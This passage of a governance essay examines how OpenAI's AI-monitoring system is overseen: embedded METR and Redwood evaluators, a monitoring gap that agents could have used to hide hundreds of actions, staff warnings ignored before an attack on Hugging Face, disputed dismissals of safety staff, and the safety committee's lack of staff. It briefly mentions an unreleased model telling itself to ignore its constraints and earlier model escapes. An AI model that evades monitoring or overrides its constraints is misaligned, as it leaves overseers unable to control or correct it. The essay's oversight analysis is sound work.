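An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works temporarily inside a developer, with access to code, documents and staff. This arrangement comes closest to combining the two kinds of oversight, because someone with no career in the company can watch events as they happen.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 for a pilot review of the company's AI monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators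 have not checked the fixes.

Two people found flaws in the system that OpenAI now relies on to detect the next incident, but the conditions were fairly restrictive. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

Earlier METR reports handled secrecy better. Both the *Frontier Risk Report* and the study of the Hugging Face attack include a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers still can't see the deleted passages, but they know that someone outside the company has read them and considers the conclusions sound without them. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent than the pilot.

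Companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor, and that publicly describing a monitoring gap might help an attacker before engineers close it. Locked devices and delayed publication address most of these concerns. Neither concern justifies withholding the full report from the board's safety committee, whose members already owe the organisation confidentiality.

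An evaluator's independence is harder to protect than the company's secrets. OpenAI decides which evaluators get access, for how long, and what they may see. An evaluator that embarrasses the company may not be invited back, and everyone involved knows this. A multi-year agreement that the company cannot end because of an unwelcome finding would help, as would a right to report directly to the safety committee. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators show that external evaluation will continue.

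### Warnings from staff

People working close to a problem are often the first to notice it. In the 1,921 fraud cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied for its 2024 report, 43% were detected through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit detected 14% and external audit 3%. Fraudsters hide what they do from auditors, so these figures somewhat overstate how much better staff are than auditors at noticing problems in general, but an understaffed test is also easier for nearby colleagues to notice than for auditors following a plan.

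At OpenAI, two employees gave such a warning months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the New York Times article in DT Next, they emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say that no new security measures followed. Other staff told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

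Reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than a recollection, but the public has not read the emails or the full replies. The employees were anonymous, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The warning was still accurate, because it concerned the monitoring of tests, and OpenAI later admitted that its monitors had not been running there.

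The two employees sent their warnings to executives who were responsible for release dates and who decided that the dates mattered more. A second route, such as the anonymous channel to directors that California now requires, would have taken the warnings to someone who was not responsible for a launch. A director could then have asked what percentage of tests were monitored, and the answer would have been alarming.

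OpenAI also has a newer channel, a framework for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It published the first six cases in September, including one about an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself to ignore its normal constraints. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) quotes an analyst who called the process a step in the right direction, but internal and voluntary. Employees can propose incidents for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement they have with the company about disclosure, according to EconoTimes. Leadership appoints that group, so these disputes stay within management.

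Warnings also come from outside the company. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. It would help a board to know how many such reports arrive each quarter and how long the company takes to act on them.

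A lack of internal reports can be a warning sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied records from the internal whistleblowing systems of more than a thousand companies and found that firms with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. People report more when they think someone will listen. If a developer with thousands of staff received no safety concerns for a year, its directors should suspect that the reporting channel isn't working.

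### The October dismissals

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Forlini (2026) sets out each side's claims in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

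OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that it found a pattern of misconduct. It has not published details. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

In a joint reply on 8 October, the three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information and deny doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had read an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. They warn that the dismissals are making colleagues afraid to speak.

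Nobody outside can tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing more confidential information or harming the people concerned. The former employees may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked if someone less troublesome had broken it. Both could be true, and the effect on colleagues would be much the same, because an engineer wondering whether to answer an evaluator's question frankly hasn't seen any such evidence either, but does know that the man whose job was to talk to evaluators lost that job.

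A developer needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, including safety staff, but an independent review beforehand can reduce the damage. If an employee has recently raised a safety concern or worked with outside evaluators, the safety committee could examine the evidence before the dismissal takes effect and confirm that the reason is genuine. The company could then tell staff that uninvolved directors had reviewed the case. Written rules on what employees may tell an embedded evaluator would also have prevented part of this dispute at OpenAI, whoever is right about the rest.

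### Who works for the safety committee

Such a review would be one more task for a committee that already has many. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and halt a release, but its members are part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired grantmaking staff. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, so it could surely afford to hire oversight staff.

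The committee may have such staff despite the lack of public evidence. It may borrow lawyers and engineers from the company, and OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general oblige the company to provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. But borrowed staff would have the same conflict of interest as an internal auditor who hopes to return to the department he is auditing. It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

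Part-time directors don't have enough time to read the alerts themselves, and they shouldn't try. Five directors who each gave the committee ten hours a month would have 50 hours a month between them, which is how long reviewers in the example above spend on alerts every day. The directors need a small permanent staff who can read the logs, question engineers without a manager in the room, plant test alerts and tell them which three things on the page are worth arguing about.

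Ten such people might cost $5 million a year, including their computing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish how much money, staff and access to its technology it gives the committee. Without any of these, the committee could still veto a release, but it would have to rely on the executives' account of why the release was safe.
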